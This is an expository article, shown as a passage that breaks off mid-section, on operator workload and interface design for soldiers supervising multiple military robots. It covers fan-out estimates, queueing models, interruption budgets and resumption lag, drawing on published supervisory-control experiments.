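# Operator workload and interface design for soldiers supervising military robots

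## What a soldier supervising robots has to do

Operator workload is the demand that uncrewed vehicles and other duties place on soldiers, relative to what those soldiers can handle. Interface design covers the control station's screens, controls and software, which the crew uses to command the vehicles and see what they are doing. Armies study the two together because they want small crews to run several vehicles at once, and any vehicle may need help while its operator is busy with another. They need to find out whether the soldiers nominally in charge can notice, understand and correct the robots' actions in time.

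In a hypothetical mission, a tracked control vehicle sits behind a ridge, with a driver and a commander up front, one robot operator at a touchscreen in the back, and four ground robots in the valley ahead. The first robot has slid into a ditch, and the operator is driving it out with a hand controller. The second sends an alert that its software has marked a warm shape in a treeline as a possible target. The video from the third freezes and its icon goes grey because a spur of rock now blocks the radio signal. The fourth is following its planned route and needs no attention. Then company headquarters radios to ask for the crew's position.

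The scene is fictional, but it is based on real hardware. In the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, used two modified Bradley fighting vehicles to manoeuvre four armed robots in live-fire exercises, according to the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (2020). The U.S. Army's *Soldiers to operate armed robotic vehicles from upgraded Bradleys*, published before the trial, describes the Bradleys' touchscreen crew stations, and Army Technology's *US Army's RCVs demonstrate capabilities during exercises* says each vehicle had room for six soldiers. Each Bradley had two robots, according to DVIDS's *Fort Carson Soldiers Complete Phase I of Next Generation Combat Vehicle Testing*, whereas the fictional crew has four, with a single operator for all of them.

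The operator gets the robot out of the ditch by teleoperation, which means driving or flying a vehicle remotely by continuous manual control. The operator runs the other three by supervisory control, which means setting goals for automated vehicles, monitoring them and stepping in when needed. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Supervisors usually perform these roles in that order, and careless planning leads to more monitoring and intervening later.

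Workload depends on the timing of tasks as well as their number. The same four events would be manageable if they arrived ten minutes apart. When they arrive together, the operator's situation awareness suffers. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) repeats the standard definition of this term, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, which for the robot behind the spur means seeing the grey icon. Level 2 is understanding what it means, in this case that the last order may never have arrived. Level 3 is anticipating what happens next, which here means having a fair idea of where the robot will be when the signal returns. An operator can easily reach level 1 without reaching the other two.

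### Four steps against the clock

Oversight, in the sense that matters here, is a chain of four steps. The operator has to notice that something needs attention, understand it, decide what to do, and have the order take effect on the vehicle. All four must finish before the chance to correct the problem has gone:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(effect) ≤ time available

Suppose the fourth robot's route runs into a friendly position that was not on the map. The robot is 90 metres away and moving at 3 metres per second, so the operator has 30 seconds to stop it. The operator takes 12 seconds to finish the radio call, 8 to make sense of the map, and 5 to decide to halt the robot. The link delay and braking take another 6. No step is especially slow, but together they take 31 seconds, so the order comes too late to stop the robot before it reaches the position.

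The chain resembles four stages of information processing that Chen and colleagues take from earlier work on automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. It differs in where it ends, because after the soldier touches the screen, the vehicle still has to receive the order and respond before the last step of oversight is complete.

An interruption can break the chain at any step, most obviously at noticing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) explains that people solve complex problems one at a time, so requests that arrive together form a queue, and a saturated operator may not realise that a particular vehicle needs help. Operators can also miss changes on a screen they are watching. In a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe, participants watched video from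 one aircraft and one ground robot and had to report whenever a target icon unexpectedly moved on the map. Half of the moves happened just as the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed. Participants were poor at spotting the moves in general and worst during the flashes. This is awkward for designers because a flashing status bar is a normal way to announce that a robot has stopped.

An operator's understanding of the situation can suffer even after an interruption ends. In Cummings (2004), another study in the review, people supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles while receiving instant messages. The messages distracted them, and they had poorer situation awareness when they turned back to the missiles. The call from headquarters in the valley has the same effect. The operator answers it in a few seconds, then has to work out again which way the first robot was facing.

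Switching between tasks itself impairs an operator's decisions. In a simulated game of robot capture-the-flag, Squire and colleagues (2006) found that changing tasks slowed responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. Chen and colleagues also use Donald Norman's older account of how people use machines to argue that interruptions do the most harm while someone is forming a plan or judging the result of their last action. An operator dealing with a stuck robot and a possible target can least tolerate an interruption at those moments.

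The last step can fail for mundane reasons. The operator may draw a new route for the robot behind the spur, then answer the radio and never press send, or may send the order while the link is down. Some control stations add a deadline. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a human vetoes the action within a set time, so if the operator is still talking when the time runs out, the machine proceeds as if the operator had consented. This is far more serious when the action is firing a weapon than when it is changing a route. Participants in a 2004 workshop on military robot interfaces repeatedly raised the need for manual override, according to the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005). They expected robots to reach impasses, and left open how an operator could drop to a lower level of automation, or take over completely, without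 chaos.

At the workshop, Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University described a Predator drone crash that involved several of these failures. The drone had a fuel problem during its descent, entered cloud, iced up and lost engine power. Its two pilots carried out the emergency procedures from their ground station but could not land it safely. The accident board found that they had become too focused on flying in conditions they had rarely met, and it also cited poor communication between them. Better attention might not have saved an aircraft without engine power, but the crash shows that one problem can occupy both members of a two-person crew flying a single vehicle.

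### Too much to do, and too little

Figures from the 2004 workshop suggest that the operator needs more than a lighter workload. Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory reported that experimental ground vehicles operated on their own for about 88 percent of the time over some 600 kilometres of runs. Human interventions lasted one to three minutes.

If one operator supervises four such robots and each gets into trouble independently of the others, no robot needs help about 60 percent of the time (0.88 to the fourth power). Two or more need help at once about 7 percent of the time, or a little over four minutes in every hour. The same shift therefore contains long idle stretches and short periods when several robots need help. Those periods would probably be worse in practice, because a robot that has to wait for help stays in trouble longer, and because rough ground or jamming tends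 to affect neighbouring robots together.

In an experiment that Chen and colleagues summarise, Cummings and Mitchell (2006) gave operators four simulated aircraft and varied the level of automation. When unexpected events forced a lot of replanning, operators did worst with software similar to a system that proposes actions and waits for consent. They could no longer combine information from different sources or prioritise their tasks, a state the experimenters called cognitive saturation. Operators whose software acted unless vetoed perceived and understood the situation best, but they were no better at anticipating what came next. They also became complacent and destroyed more targets by mistake than operators with less automation.

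Idleness harms supervision because people are bad at vigilance tasks, such as watching a machine that nearly always works. It also erodes the skills needed in a rare emergency. An operator may not have driven a robot by hand for weeks before one slides into a ditch. Manzey and colleagues (2008) gave participants an automated fault-diagnosis aid that was occasionally wrong, and about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had used the highest level of automation also performed worse when they had to return to manual work.

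Automation can still help the operator. Manzey's participants did better with the aid overall, on both the main task and a secondary one. In Chen and Joyner (2009), people who had to find and shoot at targets while also handling a ground robot could concentrate on the harder task once the robot was partly autonomous. But with automation the operator steers less and checks more, and checking takes effort too. Ruff and colleagues (2002) found that operators who had to approve each action of a system that was right 95 percent of the time reported a higher workload than those who only had to veto, because they kept double-checking the system. When vehicles can depart from the plan on their own, the supervisor must also judge quickly whether a departure makes sense for the whole mission. This is harder than steering in at least one respect, because the supervisor has to work out what the departure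 was meant to achieve.

### The attempt to reverse the ratio

Armies have wanted one soldier to control many robots for decades, but they have mostly needed several soldiers to control one robot. At a November 2004 workshop held by the National Research Council's Committee on Human Factors with support from the Army Research Laboratory, Shoemaker listed a wider span of control ("one on many") among the reasons for building more autonomous vehicles. By then, annual spending on military robotics had grown from about $40 million to $750 million in twenty years.

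People who had used robots in the field reported needing at least two people per robot. John Pye, an engineer at the firm Exponent, tested 60 portable controllers with soldiers in Afghanistan for a month and found that one robot needed at least two infantrymen, one to control it and one to watch the surroundings. Robin Murphy, who led a robot team at the World Trade Center site in 2001, also found that each robot needed two people in search and rescue. Her robots stood still most of the time while people tried to interpret the camera images, so better driving software would have saved little labour. Scott Thayer, of Carnegie Mellon University, used robots to explore abandoned mines. They had a very high level of autonomy and often received no communication from an operator, but each still needed nine operators, according to the National Research Council's summary.

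By then researchers were trying to estimate how many robots one operator could control, a number known as fan-out. Between 2008 and 2011, a NATO task group, HFM-170, took a more practical approach. According to the *Introduction* to its report (Draper and van Breda, 2012), the group was explicitly told to hold more demonstrations and discuss fewer research papers. Members met about every six months and chose 15 demonstrations in eight countries, many of them live tests with real air, land or water vehicles. They aimed to let a single operator control several vehicles, though the first demonstration listed, a Canadian one, concerned several crew members controlling one aircraft. Their list of design problems included task switching and interruption. Demonstrations are a good way to show whether an interface can work, but they are weaker evidence of how often a tired crew would miss something.

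The group's results contributed to a workshop in Prague in May 2012, whose proceedings were published as the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012). In March of that year, Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012) reviewed 53 sources for the Canadian defence department in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* and concluded that military users had not yet reversed the ratio. They also found that more vehicles per operator generally meant more workload and less situation awareness, though the effect on task performance was inconsistent. That inconsistency is a reason to interpret trials cautiously, because a crew can perform its task well enough while becoming less aware of what the robots are doing, and a score for targets found or routes completed may not reveal this. Eight years later, each control vehicle at Fort Carson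 carried six soldiers and controlled two robots.

### Three risks that feed one another

Cutting the crew lowers the wage bill, but it also raises interruption load, the share of an operator's time taken by interruptions, including the time needed to resume earlier work. The load rises because the same requests go to fewer people, so it depends directly on the control ratio, the number of operators per vehicle. Communications affect both interruption load and the control ratio. A lost link, a period in which a vehicle and its control station cannot exchange data, creates more requests, because somebody has to find out where the vehicle is and whether it received its last order. It also delays the answers to those requests. Even a working link may carry only blurred pictures, which take longer to understand. The workshop heard that ground vehicles need more detailed imagery than aircraft do,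 and that limited bandwidth restricted what they could transmit.

A made-up example shows how the effects multiply. Four robots each generate six requests an hour, and each request takes a minute and a half of the operator's time, including the return to earlier work. That is 36 minutes of work an hour for one operator, or 18 each for two. If the link deteriorates, frozen video and unconfirmed orders add three requests an hour per robot, and every request takes two minutes because the operator has to wait for replies. The total rises to 72 minutes. Two operators can share that and still have 24 minutes each in the hour to watch the robots that have not sent requests. One operator cannot keep up, and the queue grows until the link improves or somebody else takes over some of the robots.

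## Estimating how many vehicles one operator can supervise

Before a control station is built, designers want to know how many vehicles one operator can supervise. The usual first estimate is fan-out, which gives an upper limit. It is calculated from neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long an operator needs to restore the vehicle to acceptable performance.

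Each vehicle goes round a cycle. It runs alone for the neglect time, occupies the operator for the interaction time, then runs alone again. While it runs alone the operator can help other vehicles, and has time for NT ÷ IT of them before the first one needs help again. Counting the first vehicle as well gives:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each vehicle runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. The operator can attend to nine others while it runs, so fan-out is 10. This works only if each vehicle needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one, and it leaves the operator no free time.

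Real vehicles have to wait their turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added wait time (WT), the time a vehicle spends needing help before the operator attends to it:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 2 minutes reduces the estimate from 10 vehicles to 9/3 + 1 = 4. The lower figure makes more sense as a standard for the fleet than as a limit on the operator, who is often doing useful work on one vehicle while another waits. Each vehicle has a 12-minute cycle and spends 3 of those minutes waiting or receiving help, so in a fleet of four, one vehicle on average is out of action at any moment. A commander who could tolerate two out of action might accept a larger fleet.

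### Why vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of waiting, and the crew in the valley had an example of each. The robot in the ditch waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do. The robot with the possible target waits in a queue, because the operator knows about the alert but is busy driving. The robot behind the spur waits because the operator has not noticed its grey icon. Wait time (WT) counts only the last two kinds, since interaction time already includes the time the operator spends thinking about the problem.

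To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine were officer cadets or serving officers and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated real uncrewed aircraft. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The aircraft flew their planned routes by themselves. The operator rerouted them around threats, made sure they armed and fired at the right times, and answered questions from a simulated superior in a chat window.

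Three people used each of four levels of decision support:

- a table of target times, with a note of the next expected action;
- the same schedule as a colour-coded timeline;
- the timeline plus warnings of future busy periods, when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and suggestions for moving a target time to relieve them;
- the timeline plus automatic arming and firing, unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

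Waits averaged 81.5 seconds during interaction, 35.0 seconds in the queue, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem, more than twice the other two combined. Cummings and Mitchell counted time in this last category only when an aircraft needed attention and the operator was not doing another task. Typically the operator had forgotten to fire on a target and left the aircraft circling, or had let an aircraft fly into a threat area. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones.

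In the busier sessions, including waiting time lowered the estimated number of aircraft one person could manage by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the decision support. The reduction was still 36 percent with automatic arming and firing, which should have removed most of the queue. The largest loss came from aircraft the operator was not looking at, although a faster interface would have shortened the interactions and the queue.

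The warnings of future busy periods backfired. In the busier sessions, participants who had them left aircraft queuing for longer than those with automatic firing did, and took longer to notice problems. Whenever they had no specific task, they fixated on tidying the schedule, and there was always more to tidy. The software suggested fixes one at a time without checking the whole plan, so removing one clash sometimes created another. Moving one target time also usually changed when the aircraft would reach its later targets. Requests for a delay were more likely to succeed when made well ahead, which gave participants a reason to start early. Meanwhile, they lost track of the aircraft that needed help now, and large queues built up late in the session when several difficult changes of plan arrived together. In Cummings's Tomahawk simulation, some participants similarly fixated on instant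 messages instead of the missiles.

Only three people used each level of decision support, so one unusual participant could shift a group's average greatly. The overall effect of decision support on unnoticed waits was not statistically significant, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few people. Their 2006 paper used a very similar set-up and may describe the same participants, so it adds little independent support. The percentages should not be applied to another control station. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is more reliable, because it is based on all 12 participants and held in both the quiet and the busy sessions.

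### How busy is too busy

Utilisation is the fraction of working time an operator spends on tasks. If vehicles never wait, N vehicles produce a utilisation of N × IT / (NT + IT). In the example with 9 minutes of neglect and 1 of interaction, each vehicle takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so ten vehicles would bring utilisation to 100 percent. Cummings and Mitchell put the practical limit at 70 percent, citing several studies in which performance fell significantly above that level. At that limit, the operator in the example could supervise seven vehicles.

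One of those studies, *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), concerned the supervision of Tomahawk missiles. As Cummings describes the job elsewhere, the controller watches missiles and targets on a map, checks a time bar for impact times and remaining fuel, and redirects missiles in flight as the battle changes. A missile is easy to supervise because it flies itself and only occasionally needs a new target. A ground robot can require minutes of continuous driving, and an operator who is 70 percent busy with that may struggle more than one who is 70 percent busy choosing targets. Utilisation also understates the load if the software logs only clicks and commands, because this leaves out the resumption lag, the time an operator needs to get back into an earlier task.

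Queueing theory helps to explain why trouble starts well before 100 percent. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how U.S. Navy researchers treated tasks as customers and the operator as a server, with software agents and vehicles as further servers. The simplest version has one operator who handles requests in order of arrival. Requests come at random at a steady average rate. Task lengths also vary at random around their average (an exponential distribution, with many short tasks and a few long ones). The operator notices every request at once and never tires. If S is the average task length and ρ is utilisation, then:

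mean wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

For 60-second tasks, this gives the following waits before the operator starts on a request:

| Utilisation | Mean wait | Mean wait if every task takes exactly 60 seconds | Share of requests that wait over 30 seconds (varying tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 s | 30 s | 39% |
| 70% | 140 s | 70 s | 60% |
| 80% | 240 s | 120 s | 72% |
| 90% | 540 s | 270 s | 86% |

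Raising utilisation from 80 to 90 percent adds an eighth to the work but more than doubles the wait. The last column matters most for oversight, because the operator in the earlier example had only 30 seconds to stop a robot heading for a friendly position. Even at 50 percent utilisation, two requests in five would still be in the queue after 30 seconds. Letting urgent requests jump the queue would help if the software or the operator can tell which are urgent. A 70 percent limit may keep an operator productive but still be much too high when somebody has to stop a robot within 30 seconds.

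This simple model exaggerates the queue for a small fleet, because a robot that is already waiting does not send further requests. A version originally devised for mechanics looking after several machines allows for this. It can be applied to the example with 9 minutes of neglect and 1 of interaction, if those figures are averages and the actual times vary at random. A fleet of ten then keeps the operator busy 83 percent of the time, and the average wait is about 2 minutes, the same wait that cut fan-out from 10 to 4. In a fleet of four, the wait is only about 20 seconds, and the revised formula then gives a fan-out of more than seven. The estimate therefore depends on the size of the fleet in which the wait was measured. The fleet size and the resulting fan-out match at about six vehicles, assuming the operator notices everything.

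*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots manual tasks with occasional human help, estimates that one person looking after ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. With the same timings, the original fan-out formula would allow one person to supervise between 33 and 118 robots. The estimates come from measurements of a single robot, and the paper warns that the averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

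### When the vehicles, the operator or the fleet size changes

Both versions of the formula assume that the vehicles are identical and work independently, and that neglect time and interaction time stay constant as the fleet grows. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the last assumption. Twelve people sent two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to collect objects, and had eight minutes to get the objects and robots out before the maze blew up. They scored a point for each object removed and lost one for each robot left inside. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for interpreting camera images.

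The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, while teams of six and eight lost more robots than smaller teams. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the real limit was between four and six robots. Interaction time hardly changed with team size, differing by 2.34 seconds between two robots and eight, but neglect time rose steeply. With only two robots, people had time to keep changing their routes, which cut the neglect periods short. With eight, they left each robot alone until it reached its goal, and the goals were also further into the maze.

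As a result, the original formula gave a higher fan-out the more robots the test included. Its estimates were in the right range only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight robots. Adding wait time made the estimates fairly consistent but too low. None of the four published methods that Crandall and Cummings compared reliably predicted the limit they had observed. A programme that tests one operator with two prototype robots and extrapolates to eight relies on the assumption that failed here, that the measurements don't depend on team size.

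Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, ran a similar task with 64 people and again found no gain in objects collected between six vehicles and eight. Some participants had software that suggested the right city 70 to 75 percent of the time, some had vehicles that picked their own destinations unless overruled, and some had both. Only the combination significantly increased the number of objects collected compared with no aid, and the aids made no significant difference to the number of vehicles lost. The best fleet size depends partly on what a vehicle is worth, so six or eight may be sensible if the robots are cheap, even though more of them are lost.

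Operators can also allocate their attention badly. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, examined results from 16 people on the same maze task. On average, people scored worse with eight robots than with six, although they could have matched their six-robot score by leaving two outside the maze. Only three people did something like this. Most sent in too many robots, then spent the last minute rushing them out carrying nothing, and still lost some.

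Crandall and colleagues then wrote software to calculate which robot the operator should attend to next. Their model predicted that following the software's choices would add nearly three points to the score with eight robots. In a trial with 12 new participants, scores did not differ significantly whether the software chose the robot, recommended one or left the choice to the operator. When the software chose, people took about 1.6 seconds longer over each robot than when they chose for themselves, apparently because they had to work out the situation of a robot they had not picked. A computer upgrade had also made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15 and made the original prediction inaccurate. Because such a small change to the equipment can have this effect, a capacity estimate made on a desk simulator needs to be measured again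 with operators wearing gloves in a moving vehicle.

The operator's experience also affects the measurements. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experienced operators gave a robot more time to explore by itself and stepped in when they saw it failing or wasting effort. One participant of intermediate skill let a robot sit against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself. Neglect time, which is meant to describe the vehicle, therefore also reflects the operator's patience. A trial with novices could make the same robot appear to need more attention than a trial with experts would.

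Assuming identical vehicles also means assuming identical tasks, which few missions have. *FleetScape* (2026), which used a version of fan-out to choose fleet sizes for a drone inspection study, timed three kinds of intervention. Launching a drone after charging took about 5 seconds, flying one by hand about 38, and replanning a route about 51. The study combined these times into one weighted average, which is reasonable for estimating total work. But uneven task times lengthen a queue even when the average stays the same, as the two columns of waits in the table show.

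The kind of supervision matters even more. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concludes that one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 aircraft, but manage the missions and payloads of no more than three. A claim that one soldier can supervise 15 aircraft therefore needs to specify what the soldier was doing with them. The formula also assumes that the operator deals with vehicles one at a time, so it does not fit group orders like those in the 100-robot field exercise described later.

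The formula leaves out delays that occur when vehicles depend on one another, because it uses only each vehicle's own neglect time and interaction time. In the Navy scenario, one operator defends an oil platform with aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. Only the surface vessels can identify an unknown contact, and only the underwater vehicles can attack it. A working underwater vehicle may therefore sit idle until the operator looks at a picture from a surface vessel.

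The number of vehicles can also change, because robots break down, run out of power or pass from one crew to another. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as harder when more robots in a swarm were active, particularly in longer sessions. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of moment-to-moment changes in that number. Across two online studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

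The first study had 16 participants and changed the swarm size by two drones at a time, between 4 and 20. After an increase, people generally rated the workload the same as or lower than when the swarm had already been that size in the previous clip. After a decrease, they generally rated it the same or higher, as if some of the strain had carried over. The second study had 18 participants and used steps of 4 to 16 drones. The pattern in the workload ratings held for steps of four but faded for larger ones. Accuracy began to change at the larger steps, falling after an increase of eight drones and improving after a decrease of eight.

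Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people mentally start afresh, and they recommend adding drones a few at a time and removing them in larger groups. The evidence is thin because the effects in the first study were modest, the paper compares averages without reporting significance tests, and the task was only monitoring. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of the monitoring, while a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Still, their results are a reason for caution when a crew hands over two of its ten robots, because the remaining operator may not feel the benefit straight away.

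### Ruling out a design

These weaknesses mostly make the original formula overestimate how many vehicles one operator can supervise, so it is useful for rejecting plans. The experimental ground vehicles from the 2004 workshop ran on their own about 88 percent of the time, which gives a fan-out of 0.88/0.12 + 1, or about eight. Giving one operator 12 of them would create 144 percent of a full workload, and better displays could make this workable only if they made interventions shorter or less frequent. The calculation is quick and needs only measurements from a single vehicle, though the designer should first check that the operator was not intervening more than necessary.

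A fleet that passes the same check may still be too large for one operator. Cummings and Mitchell present even their revised formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control. At 70 percent utilisation, the workshop figures would allow one operator five vehicles, yet users in the field had needed at least two people per robot. The 12 percent figure covered interventions to keep the vehicles going, not interpreting camera images or watching for danger nearby. Even for driving alone, adding a fifth vehicle to the earlier fleet of four raises the time when two or more need help at once from a little over four minutes an hour to nearly seven. Only a trial with the full fleet can show whether the operator would notice every vehicle that needs help and get to the right one first.

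## Counting interruptions and helping operators resume their work

A trial with the full fleet should produce a log of everything that pulled the operator away from another task. The station's software can record vehicle requests, alarms and chat messages. An observer has to capture radio calls and spoken questions from superiors, either from a seat in the vehicle or from a recording. Each entry should list the interruption's source, start time and duration, and the task it interrupted. The entries from each source can then be counted per hour. The busiest ten minutes should be counted separately, because an hourly average hides the moments when several requests arrive together.

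This log covers an invented quarter of an hour for the crew in the valley:

| Source | Task it broke | Delay before switching | Handling time | Resumption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2, possible target | Driving robot 1 out of the ditch | 25 s | 70 s | 20 s |
| Company headquarters, by radio | Drawing a route for robot 3 | 2 s | 12 s | 18 s |
| Battery alarm, robot 4 | Checking video from robot 2 | 5 s | 8 s | 6 s |
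| Chat message from another crew | Drawing a route for robot 3 | 40 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Question from the vehicle commander | Watching the map | 0 s | 30 s | 15 s |

The operator spent 140 seconds handling these interruptions and another 84 resuming the earlier work. The radio call, the chat message and the commander's question together took 62 seconds to handle, and resuming work after them took almost as long, at 58 seconds.

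In the radio call example, the operator has placed two of five waypoints for robot 3 when headquarters calls (the alert). Two seconds later the operator lets go of the touchscreen and answers (the switch). The conversation lasts 12 seconds (the handling), and then the operator looks back at the screen (the return), which starts the resumption lag. The operator has to find robot 3 on the map, remember that the route was meant to go west of the spur, and work out which waypoint came last. The lag ends 18 seconds later, when the operator places the third waypoint. Tapping the wrong robot would not have ended it, because only a useful action counts. The 12-second call has therefore delayed the route by 32 seconds, and a robot moving at 3 metres per second covers 96 metres in that time.

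Before the trial, the analysts need to define a useful action for each task. For a route, it is the next correct waypoint. Watching a map involves no clicks, so they need an eye tracker or a planted change that the operator has to report.

### Working out the interruption load

The log supplies the numbers for a simple budget:

interruption load = interruptions per hour × (handling time + resumption lag) ÷ 3,600

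with both times in seconds. Suppose one operator supervises eight vehicles, each vehicle makes five requests an hour, and each request takes 60 seconds to handle. The 40 requests occupy 40 minutes, or 67 percent of the hour, which is just inside the 70 percent utilisation limit discussed earlier. If the operator also needs 20 seconds to resume the earlier task each time, the load rises to 89 percent.

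| Case | Interruptions per hour | Average time for each | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight vehicles, handling only | 40 | 60 s | 67% |
| Eight vehicles, with resumption | 40 | 80 s | 89% |
| Six vehicles, with resumption | 30 | 80 s | 67% |
| Eight vehicles, a quarter fewer requests | 30 | 80 s | 67% |
| Eight vehicles, resumption lag halved | 40 | 70 s | 78% |
| Eight vehicles, plus ten 15-second radio calls | 50 | 71 s | 99% |

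Cutting requests by a quarter saves the operator as much time as removing two of the eight vehicles, and the commander keeps all eight if the engineers can make them send requests less often. Halving the resumption lag saves less time than either. Ten short radio calls use up nearly all the remaining time, with 200 seconds spent on resumption and 150 on talking. Asking headquarters to call less often would therefore save more time than asking it to keep calls brief.

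The flat 20 seconds is a simplification. An operator who handles two requests in a row before returning to a route resumes it only once, so the true load could be below 89 percent. The length of an interruption may also affect how much it harms performance. *Measuring the after effects of disruption on task performance* (2017), from Sandia National Laboratories, describes tests of interruptions of 30 seconds to 2 minutes during reading, visual search and monitoring. Performance suffered afterwards in all three tasks. In monitoring, the harm did not grow in proportion to the length of the interruption, and the paper suggests there may be a threshold, which comes sooner when the task changes faster. A designer who borrows a resumption time from another control station could easily be wrong about both how long it is and how it varies with the length of the interruption.

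### Why people lose their place

The best-known explanation of resumption lag is the memory-for-goals model, which the psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published in 2002. According to the summary in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015), every item in memory has a level of activation that rises and falls, and a goal's activation decays when an interruption makes someone suspend it. Rehearsal can raise it again, as when the operator silently repeats "robot 3, west of the spur" during the radio call. A cue can also raise it by priming the goal, if the cue was present when the operator stopped and is still there on return, as the half-drawn route would be.

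Both processes seem to require effort, so an interruption that demands the operator's full attention leaves little for rehearsal. The model implies several kinds of error. The operator may not recall the suspended goal, so robot 3 never gets its route. The operator may return from the radio and start checking robot 4 instead, because that goal is more active. The operator may also remember the goal but not the last step, and then repeat or omit a waypoint. Forgotten goals may explain the circling aircraft in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, though the experiment did not test memory directly.

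The model works best for tasks that don't change while the person is away, such as a half-written letter. Robots, however, keep moving during an interruption. Hodgetts and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Dario Salvucci's argument that resuming a complex task involves reconstruction. The person has to look at the scene again and build a new picture of the problem, because remembering the old one is not enough.

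*On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, a study of simulated air traffic control, supports this view. It found that rehearsal was not an important factor in recovery, and it concludes that most of the delay may come from reorienting to a scene that has changed. Participants also had to remember to press a different key when they handed off certain aircraft, and they got this wrong 31 percent of the time on average. The researchers had expected interruptions to raise this error rate, but it did not differ between conditions, so people forget intentions in busy work even when nobody interrupts them.

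St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, combine memory and reconstruction in a four-stage model. First, before the interruption, the person may be able to prepare by choosing the moment or leaving a reminder. Afterwards, the person recovers the goal, then finds out what has changed, and in the fourth stage works out what the changes mean and responds. At the corresponding stages, the person can fail to prepare, lose the goal, miss a change, or see a change and not respond.

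St. John and Smallman consider the search for changes the most neglected of these stages. It is hard partly because the operator has to match objects in the new scene with objects remembered from the old one. A robot on the map normally has a label, so the operator can find it again. But three unidentified vehicles that have moved during a two-minute interruption may look identical. If one has turned towards friendly troops, the operator has to work out which of the remembered vehicles it was.

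### Measuring the cost with robots

In *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*, Squire and Parasuraman (2010) measured task switching in a simulated game of capture-the-flag. Participants supervised four or eight semi-autonomous robots at a high or low level of automation. They responded more slowly when they switched to a different kind of action than when they repeated the same kind, and switching took longer with high automation. The number of robots did not affect how much switching slowed them.

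If that holds for a real control station, going from four robots to eight would double how often the operator has to resume a task, but each resumption would take about as long as before. The automation result is more of a problem for designers, who usually add automation to reduce the operator's work. If new software removed 4 of the 40 hourly requests in the budget above but lengthened each resumption from 20 seconds to 30, the load would rise from 89 percent to 90 percent. The software would have to remove more than 4 requests an hour to save the operator any time.

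Participants in the capture-the-flag game chose when to switch, but a soldier usually cannot choose when headquarters calls. Switches that people do not choose may disrupt their work more. *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms* describes two experiments in which alarms directed operators to particular robots. The operators did worse than the researchers had predicted, and the paper suggests that the lack of choice may be why. This explanation would also fit Crandall and colleagues' finding that people were slower when software picked the robot for them.

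*On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested interruptions from outside and whether it mattered if they were related to the robots. Thirty-nine people who had never used a robot monitoring interface watched recorded video from either four or nine robots driving through a building. Occasionally a robot stopped, circled on the spot or turned from side to side, and participants had to select it and report the fault as soon as possible.

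Each participant did two minutes of monitoring under each of three conditions. One condition had no interruptions. In another, notifications led to questions about a video of a possibly faulty robot. In the third, they led to a short message that the participant had to retype for a colleague. Notifications appeared after 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring. The measures were the percentage of faults reported, the response time, and workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers factors such as mental demand and frustration.

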